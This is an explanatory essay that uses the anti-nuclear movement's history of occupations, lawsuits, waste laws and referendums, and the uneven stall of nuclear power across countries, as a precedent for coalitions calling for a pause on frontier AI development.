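# The anti-nuclear movement as a precedent for AI pause coalitions

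## Why do people compare the AI pause movement with the anti-nuclear movement?

The anti-nuclear movement campaigned against nuclear power plants. It began in the 1960s and peaked in North America and Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s. Governments and electricity companies had expected nuclear power to supply most of the electricity in rich countries, but during the campaigns construction slowed and then nearly stopped in many of those countries. Since 2023, another movement has asked governments to halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence, and both its supporters and its critics cite nuclear power as a precedent.

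People compare the two movements because few other cases are as similar. Nuclear power had wealthy backers, government support and an obvious use, and its opponents wanted to stop it largely because of disasters that had not yet happened. Pause advocates take a similar position on AI. Both movements also brought together people with very different motives.

### Nuclear plants and the people who opposed them

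A nuclear plant costs billions of dollars to build and often takes most of a decade to finish. Its fuel is cheap, unlike a gas-fired plant's, so most of the price of its electricity goes to paying back the money that built it. This makes delays expensive. If an electricity company has borrowed $5 billion at 8 percent, every year that the plant stands unfinished or idle adds $400 million in interest and brings in no revenue. For every commercial American reactor built in the twentieth century, the company needed one permit to start construction and a separate licence to run the finished plant, and members of the public could contest both at hearings. A company could therefore spend all the money needed to build a plant and still not know whether the regulator would let it operate.

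Opposition usually started near a proposed site. At Wyhl, a village in the wine country of south-west Germany, growers feared that vapour from the cooling towers would shade their vines. In 1975 they and thousands of supporters occupied the building site. Environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth joined the opposition, along with students, peace campaigners and some scientists, including those in the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969.

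Opponents of nuclear power most feared an accident in which a reactor's core overheats and spreads radioactive material over a wide area. Accidents of very different severity later occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). Opponents also objected to the waste, because spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years and in the 1970s no country had a permanent place to put it. Reactors also make plutonium, which can be used in bombs, as India showed in 1974 when it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

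Many opponents of nuclear power did not trust the people in charge of it. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and the utilities that vouched for the plants stood to profit from them. Opponents disagreed with one another about technology in general. Some wanted solar panels and better insulation in place of reactors, while others wanted an economy that used less of everything. Many of the same people campaigned against nuclear weapons at the same time, but those campaigns had a different history.

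### What an AI pause is

An AI pause is a halt, by law or treaty, to the development of AI systems more capable than a set limit. It targets frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The institute asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but they did not stop.

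More recent proposals go further, and would end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. PauseAI, a campaign group founded by Joep Meindertsma in 2023, wants a binding international treaty. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, the group's chief executive, describe the treaty in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). It would stop the training of the most capable systems worldwide, with means of checking compliance and a standing body to enforce it. Da Rui and Fournes reject a pause by one country alone, and say they would give up the pause if a better way of preventing catastrophe appeared.

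On 3 September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced a bill on AI. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has safety rules in place, according to Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The office likens this penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. It has not become law.

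How much the bill would stop depends on what counts as superintelligence. The announcement describes systems that surpass human intelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The permanent ban would cover much more under this wider definition.

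European campaigners have chosen yet another end point. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the institutions and member states of the European Union, asks for a temporary pause on dangerous systems until companies can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. Further down, it says the pause should last until there is a draft global treaty. These conditions could produce pauses of very different lengths. A regulator might write its rules in a year or two, but nobody knows how long a proof of safety would take, or whether one is possible.

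The name "PauseAI" also causes some confusion, because PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) calls Holly Elmore the founder of PauseAI's US branch, but Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, describes it in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* as a separate legal entity from the other PauseAI groups. The two organisations ask for similar things. The recruitment notice *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* calls for a global treaty against smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe, and for federal and state safeguards in the meantime. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, Elmore adds that representative oversight should be in place before frontier development resumes.

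Pause campaigners disagree about how to treat the people who build AI. Around the beginning of September 2026, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. Its statement, which readers quote and debate under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, condemns attacks on people's character and asks campaigners to criticise harmful actions instead. Elmore has written that working for the AI companies or defending them is wrong, and that there is no polite way to say so. Some readers thought open moral condemnation makes it easier for others to speak up. Others said it had driven away allies, including, in a few cases, themselves.

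### Who is in the coalition

The pause coalition consists of the groups that back an AI pause or a similar halt, including allies with reasons other than fear of catastrophe. Its first members were people who fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them like technology. A fair number came from circles that hoped advanced AI would cure diseases and end poverty, and some now work at AI companies. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* (2026), the web page of a protest campaign, collects statements from people with this fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Two days later, Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down".

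PauseAI belongs to this part of the coalition and wants to keep its distance from some of the others. Da Rui and Fournes list a reputation for being Luddites among the ways their movement could fail, and they want to prevent this by having nothing to do with general anti-AI sentiment. But a critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a discussion among effective altruists, complains that many in PauseAI are trying to unite all opponents of work on AI, including neo-Luddites. Both descriptions could be accurate, because PauseAI is a federation of volunteers in more than 15 countries, and its local groups may not all follow the policy its leaders set.

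Fear of extinction drew small crowds until recently. PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, had two participants. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands signed up to the group's campaign within days in September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and public warnings from AI researchers. Signing up is much easier than attending a protest, and the largest protest that da Rui and Fournes could report, earlier in the year, had 300 participants.

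Other members of the coalition care more about jobs, energy, privacy or the power of large companies. Irreplaceable is the clearest example. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it, and that it began work in August 2026. Its partners for a national walkout on 20 October included National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March, Food & Water Watch and Stop the AI Race, which protests against superintelligence. The organisers' slogan lists careers, backyards and privacy alongside lives as things they refuse to give up for AI profit. Rallies took place across 50 American cities and campuses. Despite the long list of partners, KQED's reporter found only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, with signs about unelected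 technology companies and about water for the data centres that run AI.

Irreplaceable also appeals to nuclear history, but to the campaign against weapons rather than reactors. Its model is the march of 12 June 1982, when about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. The organisers credit that march with pulling the United States and the Soviet Union back from the brink. Even if they are right, this doesn't explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors.

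The coalition also crosses party lines. On 15 September 2026 Sanders appeared at the same Washington event as Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, treats the pairing as a sign that AI is scrambling political alliances. Both men attacked AI billionaires for moving too fast, and they agree that the danger is serious. But Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, judge their policy proposals to be far apart. Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon thinks legislation would take too long and prefers an executive order from Trump (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

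Other groups share many of these grievances but don't ask for a halt. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its call for a march in London on 5 December 2026, Pull The Plug objects to surveillance, misinformation, the use of copyrighted work and damage to the environment, but it asks the British government for regulation and democratic oversight. Such a group is outside the pause coalition but could become an ally. Campaigns against data centres are in a similar position, although Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented their data centre bill of March 2026 as a pause on AI development, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

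Pause advocates and their sympathisers disagree about whether this mixture helps them. Transformer, a publication on AI and politics, quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who thinks that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring people out to protest, and that talk of extinction will not. A 2025 poll by the group Seismic partly supports him, since existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. The poll predates the surge of September 2026, which suggests that the ranking can change quickly. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries about the mixture. He expects a movement that takes on everybody's concerns to drop existential risk, because the measures that rally a crowd may not be the ones that make AI safer.

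### Two readings of the precedent

Some pause advocates find the nuclear case encouraging because ordinary people organised against a technology that governments, large companies and many experts wanted, and in much of the rich world the technology stalled. On this view, the same could happen to frontier AI, and PauseAI's effort to build a constituency of voters who care about the risk is a sensible first step.

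Others see the anti-nuclear movement as a warning. They argue that a coalition formed around fear of catastrophe produced broad, expensive rules that lasted for decades and deprived the public of a valuable technology. They think a coalition against AI, with the same mixture of motives, could do this again.

Both readings assume that the movement caused all or much of the stall. But reactors also became expensive, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, and interest rates rose. If the plants would have gone unbuilt anyway, the case gives pause advocates little evidence of what protest can do, and critics have much less to blame on the protesters.

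The warning depends on whether the stall in nuclear power was harmful. The encouraging reading does not, since a movement can succeed in stopping something it should have left alone. Judging the harm means weighing the pollution and expense of whatever replaced the missing reactors against the accidents and waste avoided. One can accept both readings and conclude that popular coalitions can stop a technology and sometimes stop a good one.

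Either lesson carries over only if AI is similar enough to nuclear power. A reactor is a huge structure on one site that takes years to build and cannot open without a licence. An AI model is software, which its owner can copy in minutes and offer to users in other countries, although training a frontier model also takes expensive equipment in large buildings. The worst outcomes people fear from AI are larger than any reactor accident, and its developers promise larger benefits than those of nuclear power.

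## How far did nuclear power stall, and has the halt lasted?

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor provides about one gigawatt, so even the low figure meant some 800 reactors. By 1994 the country had only 99 gigawatts, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a review for the government's Energy Information Administration. The country has about 97 gigawatts today.

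Officials had begun to lower their forecasts well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 1974, the commission's lowest estimate of nuclear capacity in 2000 was 850 gigawatts, and a successor agency cut it to 625 a year later, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) used a figure near the bottom of the official range and still projected that reactors would supply about two thirds of American electricity in 2000, when the actual share turned out to be 20 percent.

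The gap between forecast and outcome exaggerates the stall, because the forecasters also expected Americans to use far more electricity than they did. Lane's estimate for nuclear power alone was 4,160 billion kilowatt-hours. The whole country used about 3,900 billion in 2021, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Even without protests, there would have been no demand for the electricity from many of the reactors that were forecast but never built.

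Forecasters at the time also disagreed widely. Of the forecasts for 2000 that Lane collected, the highest, from the reactor maker Westinghouse, was about thirty times the lowest, a Ford Foundation scenario built around environmental protection.

### Orders, openings and running plants

In the United States, companies stopped ordering new nuclear plants in the 1970s but kept opening ones they had already begun until the 1990s. Most of the plants that opened are still running. Accounts of the stall often describe a single halt, which makes the anti-nuclear movement's effect look more sudden and more complete than it was.

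Electricity companies ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. They placed their last order of the century in 1978, and no reactor ordered after 1973 had opened when Gielecki and Hewlett wrote. The collapse in orders therefore began about five years before the Three Mile Island accident.

Reactors kept opening for much longer, because companies went on building many of the plants they had already ordered. The United States went from 39 operable reactors in 1973 to 111 in 1991, during the years when the movement was at its largest. In the late 1970s nuclear power was still the main source of growth in American electricity. *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, a report to Congress by the government's auditors (GAO), credits it with more than half of the increase in output since 1972.

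Companies also abandoned plants partway through construction. The Washington Public Power Supply System put off one reactor indefinitely after spending $2.1 billion and finishing 60 percent of the work. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put a picture of this plant on the cover of a report and wrote that "the present nuclear era is drawing to a close".

The reactors that did open became much more productive. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would produce if it ran at full power all year. The American average was 57 percent in 1987 and nearly 71 percent in 1992. By 2024 it was 92 percent, according to CleanTechnica's *These 5 Countries Have 71% of World’s Nuclear Power Capacity* (2025). As a result, 94 reactors produced 786 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*.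 That was 29 percent more than 109 reactors produced in 1993. Nuclear power's share of American electricity fell only from 21 percent to 17.7 percent over those years, although the country opened very few new plants.

Only two American reactors started after 1978 have been finished, as AI Impacts correctly states. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction started in 2013, and they opened in 2023 and 2024. This is probably the source of the common but false claim that the United States built no reactors between 1978 and 2023. The country completed dozens in that period that it had started by 1978.

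The short version also leaves out Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, started building this reactor in 1973, suspended work in 1985, resumed it in 2007 and began operating the reactor in 2016. The claim about construction starts still holds, but the United States did add a reactor during years when the short version suggests it added none.

### How the outcome differed by country

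The United States came close to a de facto moratorium, in which a technology is legal but rules, costs or delays keep anyone from building it. Other countries had very different results. The table uses figures from *Nuclear Power Status 2024*, a summary of the reactor data that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects from governments. Germany, Italy and Austria had no reactors operating in 2024.

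| Country | What happened | Nuclear share of electricity, 2024 | Reactors under construction, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Built a large fleet, then slowed | 67.3% | 0 |
| United States | Nearly stopped starting new plants, kept the old ones | 18.2% | 0 |
| Germany | Closed its last plants in April 2023 | 0% | 0 |
| Italy | Voted against nuclear power in 1987 and 2011 | 0% | 0 |
| Austria | Voted in 1978 not to open its only plant | 0% | 0 |
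| South Korea | Kept building, with interruptions | 31.7% | 2 |
| China | Kept building | 4.5% | 28 |

France chose nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government announced the plan without public or parliamentary debate, and developers built 52 reactors between 1975 and 1990. French opponents also held large protests but achieved far less than protesters elsewhere.

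Yet France has connected only one new reactor to its grid this century, Flamanville 3 in 2024. It already got most of its electricity from reactors, so it had less need for more. Because France had this long gap in construction after its protesters had lost, such a gap is weak evidence that protesters caused it.

Germany went further than the United States and closed working plants. No company began building a new reactor there after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in office from 1998 to 2005, then passed a law to close the existing plants gradually. In 2010 a new coalition under Angela Merkel, which included neither party, let the plants run longer. At the time, reactors supplied about a fifth of Germany's electricity.

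The Fukushima accident in March 2011 brought huge protests in Germany, and within months Merkel's government reversed itself and set a 2022 deadline for closing the country's reactors. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut off much of Germany's gas, Merkel's successor, Olaf Scholz, let the last three reactors run a little past the deadline. They closed on 15 April 2023. AI Impacts likens Fukushima to a warning shot, meaning an accident short of the worst case that changes opinion or policy. Although the accident happened in Japan, it settled the question of Germany's nuclear phase-out, which German politicians had just reopened.

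Italy and Austria held referendums on nuclear power. In 1987, the year after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear policy, and the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 percent on each. Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 planned new plants, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, a few months after Fukushima.

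Austria had finished building its only nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, when it held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to open it. Opponents won by about 30,000 votes out of more than three million. The plant never opened, and parliament banned nuclear power the following month. The vote came before the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, so a country could turn against nuclear power without an accident of that kind.

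South Korea kept building reactors, but fewer than it had planned. It aimed to get 60 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, but the share stalled at about 30 percent after Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts. President Moon Jae-in announced a gradual phase-out in 2017, and his successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, dropped it in 2022.

China has had the most active programme. It had 64 operable reactors and 37 under construction in September 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. But reactors supplied only about 5 percent of Chinese electricity in 2025, less than a third of the American share. A country's nuclear share depends mostly on what it built decades ago and how much other electricity it uses, so it is a poor guide to whether the country has halted construction.

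### Bans have proved easier to repeal than to undo

Several governments have moved to reverse their nuclear phase-outs since 2025. On 15 May 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law that had required plants to close and banned new ones. The lower house of Italy's parliament passed a law on 4 June 2026 to make nuclear power possible again. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026), a sceptical review of the revival, lists both cases. It also lists Estonia, which has never had a reactor and passed its first nuclear law in June 2026.

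Taiwan started to reverse course unusually quickly. It completed its phase-out in 2025 and has since taken the first steps towards a possible return to nuclear power, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026). By contrast, Austria has kept its ban for 48 years, and Spain still plans to close its reactors.

These changes in the law have produced little electricity so far. Belgium closed three reactors in the year it repealed its phase-out. The *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, attributes the closures to political decisions. Italy has not run a commercial reactor since 1990. A country that stops building for decades also loses the firms and workers who know how to do it, and repealing a ban doesn't bring those skills back. Gielecki and Hewlett wrote in 1994 that the lack of orders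 had already weakened American manufacturing and engineering.

Restarting a closed plant is quicker if it hasn't been dismantled, but even this can be slow, as Japan has shown. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. Utilities restarted two in 2024, Onagawa 2 and Shimane 2, bringing the number in operation to 14. In July 2026, more than 15 years after the accident, another 18 were still idle, according to *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026), an anti-nuclear campaigner's summary of the same World Nuclear Industry Status Report.

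The gap between plans and construction is wider still for new plants. At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, a group of countries pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and 38 countries have now endorsed the goal. In *The state of nuclear power in 2026*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) found that the pledge had led to only one final investment decision, the point at which backers commit the money to build a plant. That decision was for two reactors at Sizewell C in England, where construction should begin in 2027 and the reactors should produce electricity in the late 2030s at the earliest. France has chosen three sites for two reactors each but had not made a final decision on any of them by June 2026.

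The World Nuclear Association is much more hopeful than Quiggin. It calculates that the world would pass the tripling goal if governments met all their national targets. But 559 of the 1,457 gigawatts in this projection don't belong to any identified project, and companies would have to start reactors at about six times the current rate by the mid-2030s.

The revival looks more modest when only reactors under construction are counted. Green reports that there were 73 worldwide on 1 July 2026, the most since 1987 but less than a third of the 234 in 1979. China had 37 of the 73. Chinese or Russian companies, working at home or abroad, began 51 of the 52 reactors started worldwide between 2020 and 2025, and the other was in South Korea. World nuclear output reached a record in 2025, but output outside China was 14 percent below its 2006 level.

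Green opposes nuclear power, but the industry's own figures support much the same conclusion. The World Nuclear Association counts 80 reactors under construction rather than 73. In much of the rich world, then, the halt in construction has continued even after the policies and public attitudes that accompanied it changed.

### The United States loosens its rules

The United States never banned reactors, so its government has tried to end the moratorium by making them easier to license. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has overseen reactor safety since 1975. The order gave the commission at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the current level. The Atomic Energy Commission's low forecast in 1972 was for more than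 twice that capacity by 2000.

The order also told the regulator to reconsider two principles behind its radiation rules. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose of radiation, however small the dose. The other requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. Critics think the rules add expense for little or no benefit to health. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, object that nobody has a well-researched and tested replacement.

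Other orders in 2025 and 2026 moved significant licensing authority to the Department of Energy, according to Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI*, a critical legal commentary. The administration has also overhauled safety regulations without the usual public notice and comment, and narrowed environmental reviews. *Nuclear-Powered AI* warns that the department's new role could bring back the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest.

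The changes since 2025 show that a government can loosen nuclear safety rules a great deal once it wants to, although people who blame regulation for the stall often describe a regulatory ratchet, in which governments tighten the rules after each scare and seldom loosen them. The loosening took about half a century to come, and a later administration could reverse it. Opponents can also still object, for example when a new reactor seeks the approvals it needs from state utility commissions and local zoning boards. Just Security expects legal challenges that could cancel out some of the time saved.

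Nobody can yet tell whether looser rules will lead to many more reactors. The order is only a year and a half old, and a large plant takes far longer than that to build. If American construction stays rare even under easier licensing, that will suggest regulation was a smaller part of the problem than its critics believe.

### AI companies as customers

AI companies have added to the pressure for faster licensing because their data centres need a lot of electricity at all hours. Guerra and Khlaaf report that these companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. New reactors often take 10 to 20 years to develop, so most of that power can't come from new plants.

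Large technology companies have signed three kinds of nuclear deal, and only one would involve building reactors. Some are contracts to buy electricity from plants that are already running, which can help keep those plants open but don't add reactors. Amazon, for instance, has contracted for 1.9 gigawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania.

Other deals support the reopening of closed plants. Google has backed the restart of Duane Arnold in Iowa, planned for 2029. Microsoft has signed a 20-year contract for the output of Three Mile Island's Unit 1, now called the Crane plant, which its owner hopes to restart in late 2027. The 1979 accident destroyed the neighbouring Unit 2. Unit 1 was offline for refuelling at the time and did not restart until 1985. Its owner closed it in 2019 because it was losing money, so its return reverses a commercial decision rather than a victory for protesters.

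The remaining deals support small modular reactors, which usually have a capacity below 300 megawatts and which developers hope to make largely in factories. Google wants 500 megawatts from them by 2035, and Amazon is aiming for 5 gigawatts by 2039. In the main deals that Couture and van de Wiel list, all the electricity due before 2030 would come from existing reactors, and the small reactors would follow in the 2030s.

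Small reactors are not yet commercially proven. According to *Mapped* (Gerrard, 2026), a survey of projects for the construction industry, no new-generation plant on land in the West had begun commercial operation by October 2026. Canada is building one. The World Nuclear Association lists 25 proposed reactors in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 7.5 gigawatts, and none under construction.

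## How did the anti-nuclear movement turn protest into delay?

Opponents of nuclear power rarely had the votes to ban it, but they could often delay a plant, and the interest building up on its debt could hurt the project almost as badly as a ban. Delaying a plant also took far fewer people than passing a ban. A single court could order a delay, and at Shoreham, on Long Island, a county government did much to cause one.

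### Who joined, and what they wanted

In the early 1960s, residents of Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, fought a reactor that the Pacific Gas and Electric Company planned to build close to the San Andreas fault. The company gave up the site in 1964. AI Impacts traces the American movement to local fights like this one. The people involved wanted to protect their own harbour or crops, and many had no opinion about reactors elsewhere.

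Environmental groups were slower to object. In 1966 the directors of the Sierra Club, one of America's oldest conservation groups, accepted a reactor at Diablo Canyon in California because the utility agreed to leave a stretch of coastal dunes alone. David Brower, who ran the club, opposed the deal. He left in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth. The Sierra Club did not come out against new reactors until 1974.

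Many of the dissenting scientists wanted safer reactors rather than none. In 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that nobody had shown that emergency cooling systems, which flood an overheating core with water, would work in a real accident. The Atomic Energy Commission held long hearings on this in 1972 and 1973, and some of its own experts admitted they had doubts. Three engineers at the reactor maker General Electric went further, resigning in February 1976 and campaigning against nuclear power in California.

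Ralph Nader, a lawyer known for attacking unsafe cars, brought consumer advocates into the movement. In 1974 he held a conference in Washington called Critical Mass, then set up a permanent project of the same name to lobby against reactors. Nader thought nuclear power was unsafe, but he also attacked its cost. This gave people who never worried about radiation a reason to object, because utilities tried to pass the cost of late and faulty plants on to their customers.

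Peace activists joined the anti-nuclear movement because reactors make plutonium, which can be used in weapons, and they brought methods from earlier campaigns. For example, Quakers in New England trained protesters in non-violence before they went to a reactor site.

Some of the movement's allies cared little about reactors themselves. *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb's comparison of 18 countries, describes the fight over the Lemóniz plant in the Basque region of Spain. Radical nationalists took up the cause because many Basques saw the plant as a legacy of the dictator Francisco Franco and a symbol of their own powerlessness.

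These people could work together because they asked only that a particular plant not open. They never had to agree on what should replace it. A conservative wine grower and a student who wanted to overthrow capitalism could both sign a petition against the same reactor, though they could not have written an energy policy together. If the movement had needed a law to build something, it would have had to settle those disagreements first.

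### Occupying the site

On 18 February 1975, about 300 people walked into the woods outside Wyhl and stopped the machines that had just started work on a reactor. *The New Watch on the Rhine* (Milder, 2013) describes most of them as middle-aged farmers and vintners. People along the Upper Rhine had been protesting against reactors for four years, and opponents had been threatening for six months to occupy the site. Police cleared the site, but several thousand protesters retook it within days, and the occupation lasted nine months.

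While the protesters occupied the site, their lawyers went to court. A lawsuit against a German building permit normally suspended the work, but officials could override this if they judged the project urgent. They had done so at Wyhl, arguing that the region would otherwise run short of electricity. In March 1975 a court in Freiburg did not accept that a shortage was coming and withdrew the override.

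The protesters left after the state government promised that construction would not restart until the courts reached a final decision, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. In March 1977 the Freiburg court banned construction because of design flaws. A higher court lifted the ban in 1982, but the state's premier shelved the project the next year and the plant was never built. The occupation therefore delayed construction by about a year and the lawsuits delayed it by several more, by which time the government had lost interest.

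Other groups tried to copy Wyhl and found it difficult. At Brokdorf, near Hamburg, officials kept the building permit secret in late 1976 until the construction company had moved its equipment in overnight and police had sealed off the site. Two weeks later 10,000 demonstrators arrived, and some broke through the police lines. The police fought them off, there was no lasting occupation, and the plant opened in 1986.

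Yet Kolb considers Brokdorf more important than Wyhl in national politics. Before the battle, all the main parties had kept nuclear power out of the 1976 election campaign because it divided their voters. Afterwards nuclear power led the news, and regional branches of the two governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, began to oppose it.

The best-known American occupation took place at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast. On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 members and supporters of the Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of New England groups, walked onto the site. Police arrested 1,414 of them. Many refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks, which kept the story in the news. Activists in other states founded alliances on the same model.

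The occupation barely interrupted construction. Disputes with regulators over how the plant's cooling system would affect marine life delayed it longer. The Clamshell Alliance then split over tactics because some members wanted to cut through the fences and others thought this would lead to violence. The owners eventually abandoned one of Seabrook's two planned reactors, and the main owner went bankrupt in 1988. The other reactor opened in 1990 and still runs.

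### Hearings and lawsuits

A lawsuit over one nuclear plant could also delay others. In 1971 opponents of two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing rules. The new National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, but the commission had interpreted this narrowly. Its licensing boards did not have to consider an effect such as the release of heated water unless somebody raised it at a hearing, and they could rely on other agencies' standards.

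On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission must itself weigh each plant's environmental harm against its benefits, even if no one had complained. The commission chose not to appeal and rewrote its rules, and for about a year and a half it issued almost no full licences. Calvert Cliffs, the plant in the case, still opened, with one reactor in 1975 and the other in 1977.

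Most anti-nuclear litigation delayed reactors without permanently stopping them. Kitschelt (1986) notes in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* that by 1986 no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. German courts later cancelled one permit, for a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich that had run only briefly. Opponents who eventually lost could still win temporary orders, and in 1977 German courts suspended work on four plants.

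Kolb argues that lawsuits also slowed plants that nobody had yet taken to court. German officials tried to protect every permit from legal challenge by answering any objection an opponent might raise, so permits took much longer to issue.

Street protest helped the lawyers who challenged nuclear power in court. German courts rejected every suit against nuclear power while the political parties agreed on it, but the rulings became inconsistent once politicians began to disagree after 1975. The judges in the Brokdorf case asked how they could decide what the public interest was when politicians had not agreed on it.

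### Laws on nuclear waste

In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have put strict conditions on both new and existing reactors. It lost by about two to one. But shortly before the vote, the legislature had passed milder laws, partly to persuade people that they did not need the proposition. One barred new reactors until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of the most radioactive waste.

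The commission has never made that finding, and no company has started building a reactor in California since. Legislators offered the condition as a compromise, and it sounded modest, but it had almost the same effect on new plants as a ban.

Pacific Gas and Electric sued because federal law puts the federal government in charge of reactors' radiation safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed that states could not regulate that safety, but unanimously upheld the law. The justices reasoned that states have always decided which power plants they need and can afford, and that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become very expensive. They accepted California's statement that its purpose was economic and declined to look for another motive. Campaigners who feared radiation could therefore achieve their aim through a law justified on economic grounds.

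West Germany set a similar condition. The federal and state governments tied new licences to realistic plans for dealing with waste, and officials issued no construction licences for nuclear plants between July 1977 and July 1982. Companies could finish most of the plants they had begun before then, but they started only three more.

### Referendums

Referendums let opponents win without persuading a government, but voters often had other concerns. Austria's Social Democrats called the 1978 vote on the Zwentendorf plant because they expected to win it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky then suggested that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. The conservative party was officially neutral, but most of its leaders urged a no vote. Kolb regards the narrow no vote as something of an accident and thinks the plant would very probably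 have opened if those leaders had stayed silent.

The Italian vote of 1987 was less close. Italian referendums can only repeal existing laws, so opponents could not put nuclear power itself to a vote and instead picked laws that the nuclear programme relied on. One question concerned the national government's right to choose a site when local authorities refused, another concerned payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the third concerned whether the state electricity company could take part in nuclear projects abroad. The vote came a year after Chernobyl, and politicians took the result as a vote against reactors in general and closed the plants.

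Elsewhere governments caused the delay themselves by promising to consult the public. To calm opponents, Ireland's government agreed in 1978 to hold an inquiry into a planned reactor at Carnsore Point, where about 15,000 people had gathered for a festival against it. The inquiry never took place, the main opposition party dropped its support for nuclear power, and in 1980 the government postponed the plant for good. In the Netherlands, supporters of nuclear power backed a national debate on energy, hoping to contain the protests. Before the debate could begin, an election brought in a coalition that stopped the plans for three new reactors.

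### Into party politics

German activists began to run for office in the late 1970s and had some effect before they won any seats in the national parliament. A party needs 5 percent of the vote to enter most German parliaments. In Lower Saxony in June 1978, an environmental list won 3.9 percent and no seats, but the Free Democrats fell to 4.2 percent and lost all of theirs. A governing party could now lose all its seats in a parliament because a few percent of voters cared about reactors.

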